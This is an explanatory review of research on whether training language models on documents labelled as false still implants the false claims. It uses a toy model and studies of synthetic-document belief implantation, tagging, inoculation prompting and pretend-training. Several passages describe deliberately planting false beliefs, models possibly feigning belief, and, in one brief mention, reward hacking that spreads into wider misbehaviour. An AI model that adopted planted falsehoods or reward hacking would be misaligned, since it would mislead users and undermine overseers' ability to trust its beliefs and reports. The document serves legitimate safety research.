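A model that reads news also needs to distinguish what the reporter presents as true from what a quoted source presents as true. Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested this in *Zero-Shot Belief* with expert-annotated news text. In their example, a company "said it is phasing out legacy routers", which commits the company, but not the reporter, to the truth of that claim.

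The models had to list each event, the person or organisation describing it, and how firmly that source presented it as fact. Scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both missing and incorrect answers. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the author's own commitments, with 78.9, but the highest score on commitments the author attributed to others was only 25.3, by DeepSeek R1.

The low score exaggerates the problem, because an answer earned credit only if all its parts matched the annotation. Of the 326 errors the researchers counted for DeepSeek R1, 150 concerned which words count as events. In another 123, the model named the wrong source, often presenting a quoted claim as the author's own. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

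Identifying who made a claim does not show whether the writer quoting it agrees. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) describes stance detection as sorting texts by whether they support a claim, oppose it or are neutral. A news report that quotes a claim without comment belongs in the neutral group.

Questions are harder to classify. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) describes a language model mistaking posts that asked for evidence about a rumour for support of it. This was a single example chosen for analysis, so it does not show how common the error is.

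*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models finetuned to sort Reddit replies into "belief", "fact-check" and "other" did better than general language models prompted without examples.

### When quotation hides endorsement

A filter that ignored every claim in quotation marks or after a reporting verb would spare rebuttals, but it would also let people spread a claim by quoting it with approval. A post that says "as this brave doctor explains" before a false claim about vaccines endorses the claim while attributing it to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues warn that speakers can hide their real intention by mentioning harmful language, and that their own remedy might let through harmful posts framed as counterspeech.

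One post in their data looks like a rebuttal. Its author quotes people who say that a Covid vaccine exists, answers "Actually, no" and calls the shot an experimental gene therapy. The post contains quotation marks, a reporting verb and a denial, but the claim it denies is true. A model can't detect this from those cues without some information about vaccines.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether classifiers can distinguish using a slur from condemning it in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote 72 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence labelled as using a slur against a woman and one condemning the same slur. They hid the slur so that only the surrounding words could help. The best of five simple classifiers flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 sentences labelled as uses.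 A frontier language model got every pair right, though the sentences are short and follow fixed templates.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. Gligorić and colleagues' main example of a use translates as "She was called", followed by the slur. The sentence reports an insult without showing whether the writer approves. They also label the chief justice post a use of misinformation, but its writer calls the judge's ideas "delusions" and so seems to reject them. A model that classed the post as a mention would be marked wrong, although that looks like the better reading. With only two labels, neutral reports have to be given one or the other, so some of the measured errors will be disagreements about which label fits.

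Knowing a post's stance is also not enough to decide whether it is harmful. Reclaimed slurs are used without hostile intent, but the words of a post may not reveal whether its author belongs to the group the slur targets. The annotators whose judgements Chance and Chang relied on had to assume that the author did. Gligorić and colleagues point out that counterspeech can itself be a form of harassment when people use it to pursue political opponents. A reply can reject a false claim and still abuse the person who made it, so a moderator has to judge the reply's own words as well as the ones it repeats.

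## Why training on a refutation can teach the claim

Training on a refutation makes the words it repeats more likely, and the loss formula helps show when they also become more likely in other text.

### The loss for a labelled claim

Suppose a training document opens with a falsity label *m*, such as "Notice: the passage below is false", and continues with a claim made of the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on. The claim's part of the training loss is

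L = −Σ log p(cᵢ | m, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Each term depends on the probability the model gives the next token of the claim, given the label and the claim so far. A token with probability 0.02 adds about 3.9 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training can lower this sum only by making the claim's tokens more probable. The formula is the same for a document that endorses the claim, but with a different *m*.

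The loss depends only on the probability of the claim after the label, so a model that stored a separate prediction for every context could raise that probability without changing the others. But a user who asks how hot the oven should be doesn't include the label, so the effect on the answer depends on how much of the increase carries over to text without it.

### A toy model

An illustrative model, with numbers chosen for convenience, completes "Cakes are baked at" with either 450 or 350. It has two adjustable numbers, *b* and *w*. The score for 450, or logit, is *b* + *w* when the label is present and *b* when it is absent. The probability of 450 is p = 1/(1 + e^−score). At the start *b* = −4 and *w* = 0, so this probability is about 2% with or without the label.

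Training on labelled documents then continues until 450 has a probability of 0.9 after the label. This requires a score of about 2.2, which is a rise of 6.2. The loss depends only on the sum of *b* and *w*, so its slope is the same for both, and gradient descent raises each by 3.1, to *b* = −0.9 and *w* = 3.1. The probability of 450 without the label is now about 0.29, even though every training document carried the label.

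The even split is an assumption. The more strongly the label registers inside the network, the more of the rise it accounts for. If the labelled score is *b* + *kw*, where *k* is the label's strength, the label accounts for *k*² times as much of the rise as *b* does.

| Label strength *k* | Final *b* | Probability of 450 without the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model ignores the label) | 2.2 | 90% |
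| 0.5 | 1.0 | 72% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 2 | −2.8 | 6% |
| 3 | −3.4 | 3% |

A label also takes over more of the work if it already makes the claim likely before training. With *k* = 1 and *w* starting at 3, the unlabelled probability ends at about 8%. Inoculation prompting uses this effect to keep a model from picking up unwanted behaviour. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour, so the training examples become less surprising and leave less for the model to learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the head start as

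log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

This is how much more likely the untrained model is to give a response *y* to a request *x* with the instruction (Cₛ) than without it (C₀). *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions work only if their meaning fits the behaviour. A notice that only labels the text as false is probably a poor fit in this sense, because it doesn't indicate that the false figure will be 450.

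### Adding documents that state the truth

When the toy model is trained only on labelled documents, the claim's opening words always appear with the notice, so the data can't separate *w* from *b*. Adding unlabelled documents that give the correct figure separates them, because training on those documents lowers *b* without changing *w*.

The first run ended with *b* = −0.9. If training continues from there with a learning rate of 1, a step on a labelled document raises both *b* and *w* by 0.10, and a step on an unlabelled one lowers *b* by 0.29. After one of each, *b* is about 0.19 lower and *w* about 0.10 higher, and repeating the pair makes the prediction depend more on the label. If the two kinds are mixed equally from the beginning, the unlabelled probability is about 14% when the labelled one reaches 90%. The unlabelled probability keeps falling slowly after that, because a lower *b*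 and a higher *w* together fit both kinds of document better.

For cakes, plenty of recipes keep *b* low. An obscure rumour may have few or no competing documents, and the debunking articles may be most of what a model sees about it. The correct answer may have some advantage beyond its frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one, though this preference weakened when the false answers followed a rule the models could learn.

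Experiments with tagged documents show a similar division in real models. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tag containing the false fact that the document supported. They masked the loss on the tag, so the model saw it but was not trained to predict it. With the tag present, the model came to accept the facts equally well within 64 steps at all three learning rates tested. Without the tag, its acceptance stayed at the untrained level at the lowest rate, but it came to believe the facts at both higher rates.

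In the toy model's terms, the three runs reached the same *b* + *w* with different values of *b*. A test that always included the tag would not have shown this difference. The tag also spelled out the fact, which gave it a much larger head start than a bare notice would have, so the clean separation at the lowest rate may not occur with ordinary falsity labels.

Tagging training documents may reduce one effect of training but not another. Slocum and colleagues put a masked, meaningless tag before each synthetic document and trained on web pages alongside them, because the finetuned model otherwise kept bringing up the implanted subject. When asked how US regulators assess drugs for rare diseases, one model trained without these measures brought up false trial results for a drug against ALS, a nerve disease. The tag and web pages made these intrusions rarer but did little to weaken the belief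 itself. The model apparently came to associate raising the subject with the tag, but still held the belief without it.

### "Not", notices and verdicts

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a denial can influence only the predictions that come after it. A later question will be about the number in the cake claim.

| Text | What the model has read before "450" | Can the denial help to predict "450"? |
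|---|---|---|
| Cakes are not baked at 450°F. | Cakes are not baked at | Yes, from two words away |
| Notice: the passage below is false. Cakes are baked at 450°F. | The notice, then "Cakes are baked at" | Yes, from the sentence before |
| Cakes are baked at 450°F. Verdict: false. | Cakes are baked at | No |
| 450°F is too hot for cakes. | Nothing | No, but the topic comes later too |

In the toy model, *w* can come from "not" in a negated sentence or from a label before the claim. "Not" is closer to the number, which may make it easier to use, but it is also a single common word. In either case, some of the rise can still go into *b*.

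A verdict after the claim is different. If *v* stands for its tokens, the loss for the whole document is

L = −Σ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) − Σ log p(vⱼ | c, v₁, …, vⱼ₋₁)

The first sum doesn't include the verdict, so it is identical to the sum for a document that sincerely makes the same claim, and the entire rise has to come from *b*. In the toy model, the result is 90%, the same as with no label. Real debunking articles teach the claim less strongly than this if they attribute it before repeating it, because a phrase like "a tip on baking forums holds that" comes early enough to act as a label.

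The verdict is not wasted. Its own loss teaches the model to predict "false" after the claim, and this also changes weights that process the claim's words. A model trained this way might therefore answer correctly when a user quotes the claim and asks whether it is true, yet give 450 when asked for an oven temperature. If the verdict adds that the usual setting is 350°F, it trains the correct number as well. (BERT, which reads in both directions, could use a later verdict when predicting the number.)

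The last row of the table concerns the order of topic and answer. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking made-up aliases to famous people. Each definition contained a tag, an alias and a name, which they tried in all six orders. The model did very poorly at naming the person behind an alias when the definitions put the alias after the name. This matches the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

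By analogy, training on "450°F is too hot for cakes" should make a model less likely to answer 450 to a question about cakes than training on "cakes are not baked at 450°F" would. This extrapolates from aliases to baking advice, and the prediction would fail if the article's headline had already mentioned cakes.

### Three explanations

The toy model shows that training on a claim labeled false can still teach the claim, but it does not explain why this would happen in real networks. There are at least three possible reasons.

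| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence | The model learns that "cakes" and "450" go together, whatever the text asserts | Denials and labels barely matter, repetition matters a great deal, and the knowledge is shallow |
| Shared parameters | The model uses the label, but the weights that produce 450 after it also work without it | The leak depends on the learning rate, the label and the other documents in training |
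| Weak learned meaning | The model has not learned that a falsity label should change what it takes from a text | Labels start to work once training makes them useful for predicting other text |

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and public training data, favoured answers that often appeared with the subject of a fact in that data. They counted how many training documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents. Nokia, the correct answer in the test set, appeared with it in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. Larger models and finetuned ones also favoured answers that often appeared with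 the subject.

Some of that 38% is due to arithmetic, because when the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count. In that group the figure was 95%. The counts also ignore what the documents assert, so a debunking article counts the same as an endorsement. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides causal evidence by replacing documents in a batch of training data with ones in which the two halves of a fact appeared together, then retraining the model from a saved checkpoint. Accuracy rose on those facts and hardly changed on others. The results also suggest that documents that don't contain both halves contribute to learning a fact.

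In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) finetuned models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten phrasings. They then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were nearly equal, so the models had linked the two names without distinguishing "is" from "is not".

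The link was also shallow. LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered every direct question about the facts, but only 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts. When the training text conveyed the same facts indirectly, for example by giving each city a colour and then naming the colour of Andoria's capital, the second figure rose to 92.5% and the models did distinguish "is" from "is not".

If training on plain statements leaves a link that "not" doesn't affect, training on plain denials might well leave the same link. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements. A small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues comes closer to testing it. They replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and finetuned a model on the definitions alone. "Not" had some effect, since the model relied more on the "is" definitions when asked who an alias referred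 to. But the model showed no such preference on questions about the person's life, such as the country they lived in.

Deep beliefs are also hard to explain by co-occurrence. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the cake claim also used 450°F in the smart-oven task, and they found that training on more varied documents improved this kind of transfer. Co-occurrence seems to better explain what a model learns from a few sentences repeated with small changes than what it learns from thousands of different documents. It also can't fully explain the effect of labels, because disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the most implausible of Slocum and colleagues' false facts.

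The case for shared parameters starts from how gradient descent works. For a small step with learning rate η, training on a document changes an answer's log-probability by approximately

Δ log p(answer) ≈ η · (g_document · g_answer)

where the first *g* is the direction in weight space that most improves prediction of the document, and the second is the direction that most raises the answer's probability. The answer becomes more likely whenever the two directions overlap. In the toy model they are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, 0), which overlap because both include *b*. A label prevents the leak completely only if it makes the overlap disappear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured such overlaps in their model and found less of it for definitions under a tag that had marked misleading ones in earlier training.

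Sutradhar and Roger's learning-rate results fit this account best, because the tag and its meaning stayed the same while the amount that leaked into untagged answers changed. Co-occurrence alone would not lead us to expect that the lowest rate could teach the tagged facts fully without changing untagged answers.

Evidence for the third explanation comes from varying the source of a claim, a cue that a human reader would take seriously. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and the resulting beliefs were about equally strong. Models can learn to treat sources differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained them to do so using meaningless tags that predicted which definitions would agree with other training data. Ordinary web text may provide a less clear signal of which sources are reliable.

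Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Tracking whether a text is truthful helps a model only if it improves later predictions, which it can do when false statements cluster. In their data, they do. About 2.1% of the event mentions in a set of news articles were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But in their idealised setting, the benefit peaks at 1 bit per prediction, when half of all texts are false. With 2% false, it would be about 0.15 bits.

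They also trained a very small transformer and found that it memorised individual associations within a few steps and learned to separate true from false text much later. A short finetuning run might therefore teach a claim before it teaches the model to use the label. Unlike the small model, large pretrained models already encode something about truth when finetuning starts.

All three explanations can be true at once. In the toy model, pure co-occurrence means *k* = 0, a weakly understood label means a small *k*, and shared parameters are the reason *b* rises at all. The evidence is strongest for shared parameters, because experimenters tested that explanation by changing the leak directly. It is harder to tell how much the other two add for real falsity labels, because the experiments mostly used tags or affirmative statements.

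### Why models still know that Hogwarts is fictional

Novels make thousands of false statements without labeling them as false. Models rarely present a fictional school of magic as real, but they do learn what the stories contain. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on invented documents alone made models better at predicting the answers to questions about those documents, but no better on real trivia.

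Training on famous fiction does little harm, partly because its distinctive names signal that it is fiction. "Hogwarts" appears almost only in stories and in writing about them, so a question about Hogwarts contains a cue that was present in training. A question about cakes contains no trace of the notice that appeared above the dragon's claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Many unlabelled documents also state the truth about famous fiction, such as encyclopedia entries that call Hogwarts a fictional school, while the dragon's claim has no comparable supply of documents correcting it.

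Models may also learn to distinguish kinds of speaker. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group text by truthful and untruthful sources. Their evidence is that finetuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on unrelated topics. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models could speak as historical figures with little change to their internal representation of truth, although more intensive character training began to shift it. If a network can represent what a character would claim separately from what is true, training on a novel can teach it the characters' claims without much effect on what it represents as true.

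Finetuning on unrelated documents can blur a model's distinction between fact and fiction. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked Qwen3-14B to complete "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is". The probability of "real" rose from 1% to 55% after finetuning on synthetic documents about the hidden habits of AI models. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, which rules out co-occurrence as an explanation, but shared parameters can explain the change.

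The 55% may overstate how much the model believed in wizards. Probes of its activations also showed a smaller gap between real and invented entities, but mainly because the real ones looked less real than before. Putting a masked tag before every document cut the average probability of "real" for well-known fictional entities from 52% to 26%. The tag also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach, by 13 points on the researchers' 100-point scale.

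## Experiments with training documents marked as false

The tags in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment identified the fact that each document supported but did not label it as false. Slocum and colleagues put warnings that the content was false at the top of documents arguing for false claims. They trained a model on these documents and found that it still came to believe the more plausible claims.

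### Twenty-four false facts

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts and sorted them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Specialist knowledge |
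| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV tour. | News reports in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In December 2024 the Syrian government crushed an uprising against Assad. | Nothing the model has read |

The cake claim is in the egregious class. Besides the odd temperature, the full version includes instructions to use frozen butter and to add vinegar and boiling water to the batter.

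Each fact started as a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model listed the kinds of document that might exist in that world, came up with ideas for each kind, then wrote and revised the documents. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the usual 40,000 per fact came to about 20 million tokens. In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them.

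### How they measured belief

The simplest measures are direct questions. In one, the model answers an open-ended question about the subject, and a second model, Claude, judges whether the answer fits the false version or the true one. In another, the model answers a multiple-choice question that offers both versions. In a harder test called Context Comparison, the model reads full descriptions of the true world and the false one and decides which is more likely.

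Other tests never mention the claim. Besides programming the smart oven, a model trained on the cake claim had to describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model kept the belief when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

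Models finetuned on unlabelled documents passed most of these tests and failed mainly on the egregious facts. Models that were only given the false fact in a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also used it in their work, but often gave it up when challenged. Finetuned models could also be inconsistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

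Slocum and colleagues then examined the models' internals with probes trained on true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. For facts outside the egregious class, the probes mostly classified the implanted version as true and the correct version as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the false facts but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Detection does not show that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

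A bigger worry is that the measures may not distinguish belief from pretence. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that repeats part of the earlier work behind this method, describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B was given a false fact in its prompt and told to pretend it was true. With no training on the fact, the model scored 100% on the four belief measures from that earlier work. It still scored close to 100% after further prompts meant to shake the belief.

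Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. Their model that was pretending to believe the claim did well on direct questions but badly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Both checks used versions of the same instruction, so the result seems to depend heavily on the wording and on which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that a belief implanted by finetuning is about as hard to verify as any other, since the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence of belief on its own, but stronger evidence if the model also uses the claim unprompted and keeps to it under pressure.

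### Warnings at the top of the page

For the labelled versions, Slocum and colleagues kept the text supporting each false fact and changed what accompanied it. They also tried synthetic chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant's reply supports the false fact.

| Format | What they added | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A line saying that the document is synthetic and is there to make models believe something false | Lower for egregious facts, little or no change for the others |
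| Documents | The same line, a summary of the false story and a guide to which parts are false | Lower for egregious facts, little or no change for the others |
| Documents | A line calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious facts only |
| Chats | A warning at the start of the user's message | Lower for egregious facts only |
| Chats | A warning at the start of the assistant's reply | Lower for egregious facts only, and by slightly less |
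| Documents | A summary of the false story and an instruction to pretend that it is true | None for egregious facts, much lower for others on Context Comparison |
| Chats | A system prompt with the false story and an instruction to pretend that it is true | None for any class |

The warnings came before the claims, so the model could use them to predict the text that followed. When Slocum and colleagues gave the models the labelled documents in context and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and identified them as false. Training on the same documents still implanted the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either does not use its ability to judge a document while training on it, or detects that the document is false but learns its content anyway.

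The experiment does not distinguish between these, but a related result suggests that general knowledge about fake documents does little to stop a model from believing them. Before implanting the false facts, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, in which people train models on invented documents to change their beliefs. The model still came to believe the false facts as strongly as it did without this extra training.

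When the original Llama was shown 40 of the unlabelled training documents for a fact, it usually rated them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with a printed warning. After training, it rated documents about its own implanted fact as more realistic, and for some of the plausible facts it rated them above real web pages.

The warnings may have worked for egregious facts because belief in these was weaker to begin with. Slocum and colleagues found that they could predict how well a fact would take hold from the probability the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before this training. This probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility out of ten worked less well. A warning may weaken the training by a similar amount for every fact, but make a difference only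 where the model's earlier knowledge already works against the claim. This is a guess, but it would explain the pattern without assuming that models pay more attention to warnings on absurd documents.

If that explanation is right, the way belief was measured may partly explain why the warnings showed no effect on plausible facts. In a separate test of corpus size, the model already showed high belief in the subtle and before-cutoff facts on direct questions after 10,000 documents. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, the full 40,000 would have the same effect as 10,000 documents without warnings, and the answers to those questions would barely change. A test with fewer labelled documents would be more sensitive.

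The scoring could also hide an effect of the warnings, because Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers to the open-ended questions. A warning that made the model vaguer but not correct would leave the score unchanged. The after-cutoff facts are weak evidence here because the model often favoured the false version of those events even before training on the labelled documents, since the true events were surprising. A high score after training therefore need not come from the documents.

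Even so, the warnings don't work as a safeguard. At the scale Slocum and colleagues used, the model would still have repeated the false claim about methane to a reader who asked about Roman concrete.

### Telling the model to pretend

Telling the model to pretend is an odd remedy, since it asks the model to assert the falsehood. Each training chat had a system prompt that labeled the facts as false and instructed the model to treat them as true when talking to the user, and the assistant's replies did so. When Slocum and colleagues removed the system prompt at test time, the model answered as if the training had not changed its beliefs.

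One hypothesis is that training changed a part of the model that handles roleplay and left the part that answers truthfully as it was. A warning alone would not have this effect, because it gives the model no reason to play a role. The evidence for this claim about the network's internals is behavioural.

The toy model in the previous section gives a simpler explanation, with no separate roleplay component. A chat model that has just read the false story and an instruction to go along with it will already give replies much like those in the training data, so it has little left to learn, as in inoculation prompting. The longer warning summarized the story without giving that instruction, and it still failed for plausible facts. This may be because a model that knows the false story still expects a truthful reply until it is told to pretend.

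The two accounts make different predictions. If the head start explains the protection, a condition's loss before training should predict how strongly the model comes to believe the claim. If the updates change the model's roleplay instead of its beliefs, the protection should hold even when the replies contain many details that the prompt didn't reveal, so that the model still has a lot to learn.

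Either account can explain why the instruction worked less well in documents. A chat model has had much more training in following system prompts than in following a line above a news article. If the instruction to pretend appears at the top of an article, the model may just continue predicting the article. However, the successful version used chats, put the instruction in the system prompt and included the false story, while the warnings that failed in chats were in the user's message or the reply. It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributed.

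A tag's position alone does not seem to keep belief from leaking into answers given without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger also placed their tags above the documents, in the system prompt, but when they trained only on tagged documents, the belief score without the tag was 0.56 out of 1 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest. They contained the leak by adding ordinary requests paired with the original model's own answers, some with no tag and some with an empty or irrelevant one. The clean separation described in the previous section therefore depended on the other training data.

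### Who makes the claim, and how consistently

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, changing the institutions behind a claim had little effect on the models' belief in it (see the previous section). Rewriting the documents in lay language lowered belief somewhat, most clearly on Context Comparison. Technical vocabulary may work as a mark of authority. Alternatively, the plainer documents may have been vaguer, or may have prepared the models less well for a test that uses technical descriptions.

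Models show a similar weakness when they read claims in a prompt. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between a source's reliability and how far models changed their answers was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the source's popularity. Newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones but not at favouring reliable sources. When a prompt made the models rate each source first, the correlation was 0.09 with actual reliability and 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore partly acted on their ratings, but those ratings were often wrong. Training on a document does not include this rating step.

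Slocum and colleagues found much larger effects when they changed what the documents said. They started with a poor set that contradicted the intended story in places, supported it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Then they had Claude revise the set in different ways. Making the documents either more consistent with the story or more direct in stating it raised belief substantially, while making them look more realistic had much less effect.

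This is consistent with the warnings' failure. A one-line disclaimer contradicts the claim once, but the document's other several hundred words consistently support it, so nearly all of the training on that document teaches the model to predict text that asserts the claim.

### When answers and decisions differ

Slocum and colleagues tested the benefit of varied documents by comparing sets of 40,000 texts, which ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents written from many different prompts. A model trained only on paraphrases could state the false fact about as readily as the other models but made less use of it.

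*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses false training text that carries no warning, so it does not test the effect of labels. It does show that a single question can be a misleading test of what a model has learned.

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeated 1,000 times per country in a few set phrasings. They trained control models on the same number of true statements. They tested each model directly by checking whether it gave the true or the false capital the higher probability. They also used a game to test whether the false fact affected a decision. In the game, a simple program holds eight city cards and must pick the capital of a given country. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and chooses the card that best fits the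 answers. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true training | False capital picked in the game, after false training | Right capital picked, after true training | Right capital picked, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
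| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

On the direct test, all eight models looked almost completely misled, but in the game they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Accuracy often fell by more than that, because a model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can lead the program to a third city.

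The game exaggerates the gap because the program is built to tolerate a wrong answer. Any two cities have different correct answers to four of the seven questions, and the false capital can beat the true one only if it matches the model's answers to at least three of those four, or to two with a tie-break. But the gap was already present in the uncorrected answers. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false one 42% of the time, against 27 to 29% for models with true training. The repetitive training sentences probably matter too, as they seem to have in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with plain statements.

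A correct direct answer can be just as misleading. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. Between two models trained on true statements, the same change happened about three times in comparable games. False training had shifted the model's preferences a long way, but the direct test showed only which capital it preferred, not how strongly.

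Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a Qwen model by training it further on true statements. Where the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the model went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. Yet it won only 10.8% of its games, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while control models with the same extra training won 88.4%. The repaired model rarely chose the old false capital, but on yes-or-no questions it answered "true" about half the time, whatever the facts were. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the repaired model won 82.7% of its games. Real web text is closer to this second case, since a false claim seldom replaces every correct one.

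Their other experiment used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 such passages among ordinary text, where they made up less than 2% of the tokens. (The main text names the model as Qwen3.5 and the appendix as Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

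Arson arrests were stated as fact in 15 of the model's 36 summaries and briefings about the fires. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Tian and Rizoiu did not count denials or quotations without endorsement. Seven of the 15 answers put the number of arrests at 183, while others put it at 13 or 133.

New passages varied the number and the wording separately to test what each part of the posts had taught. Passages that said "arrests for arson" produced claims of arrests in 58% of answers, even with the correct number, 24. Passages that accurately described charges produced no such claims, even with the inflated number. An audit that searched a model's answers only for the false figure would therefore miss the false claim about arrests. Similarly, a falsity label could stop a model from repeating the figure that a test asks about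 but not the story around it.

Correct information in the prompt helped more than the training results might suggest. When Tian and Rizoiu explained how the legal categories in the question differed, the misled models did not claim arson arrests in any of 12 answers, though three answers still gave the wrong number of charges.

Implanted beliefs can also fail to shape what a model learns from later training. Training a model on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule instead of doing the task, can lead it to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this by first training a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. This was a demanding test, because the method works best on isolated facts and the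 belief concerned values and the model's own situation.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Two other groups of experiments support the basic finding that synthetic documents can implant false beliefs. The experiment in the forum post on pretending trained Llama 3.3 70B three times over on 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that honey spoils. The model then scored between 48 and 78% on four belief measures. Comparable facts had scored between 45 and 80%, by the author's rough reading of the original charts.

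To compare with their tagged method, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 Qwen3-8B models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, these models kept their beliefs under challenge better than models that had only read the fact in a prompt. The trends were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Sutradhar and Roger kept ambiguous answers in the total when they calculated belief rates, which makes the measure stricter.

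The study also added a new internal test, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards and counts words such as "false" and "wrong". In a finetuned model, these words appeared for false facts it had not been trained on but hardly at all for its own implanted fact. This supports the claim that the models are not just playing along, although a model could in principle do so without these words appearing. The study is not fully independent, since Roger also co-wrote the earlier work that introduced the method.

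The evidence on falsity labels is narrower than the evidence on implanting beliefs in general. Neither the post nor Sutradhar and Roger's paper repeats the experiments with warnings or pretend training. Slocum and colleagues found that training on unlabelled documents implants beliefs in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, at least as strongly in the larger ones, and that training on synthetic chats also implants beliefs in the GPT-4.1 models.

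### From finetuning to ordinary pretraining

A model's original training, or pretraining, differs from these experiments in ways that could make labels either more or less effective.

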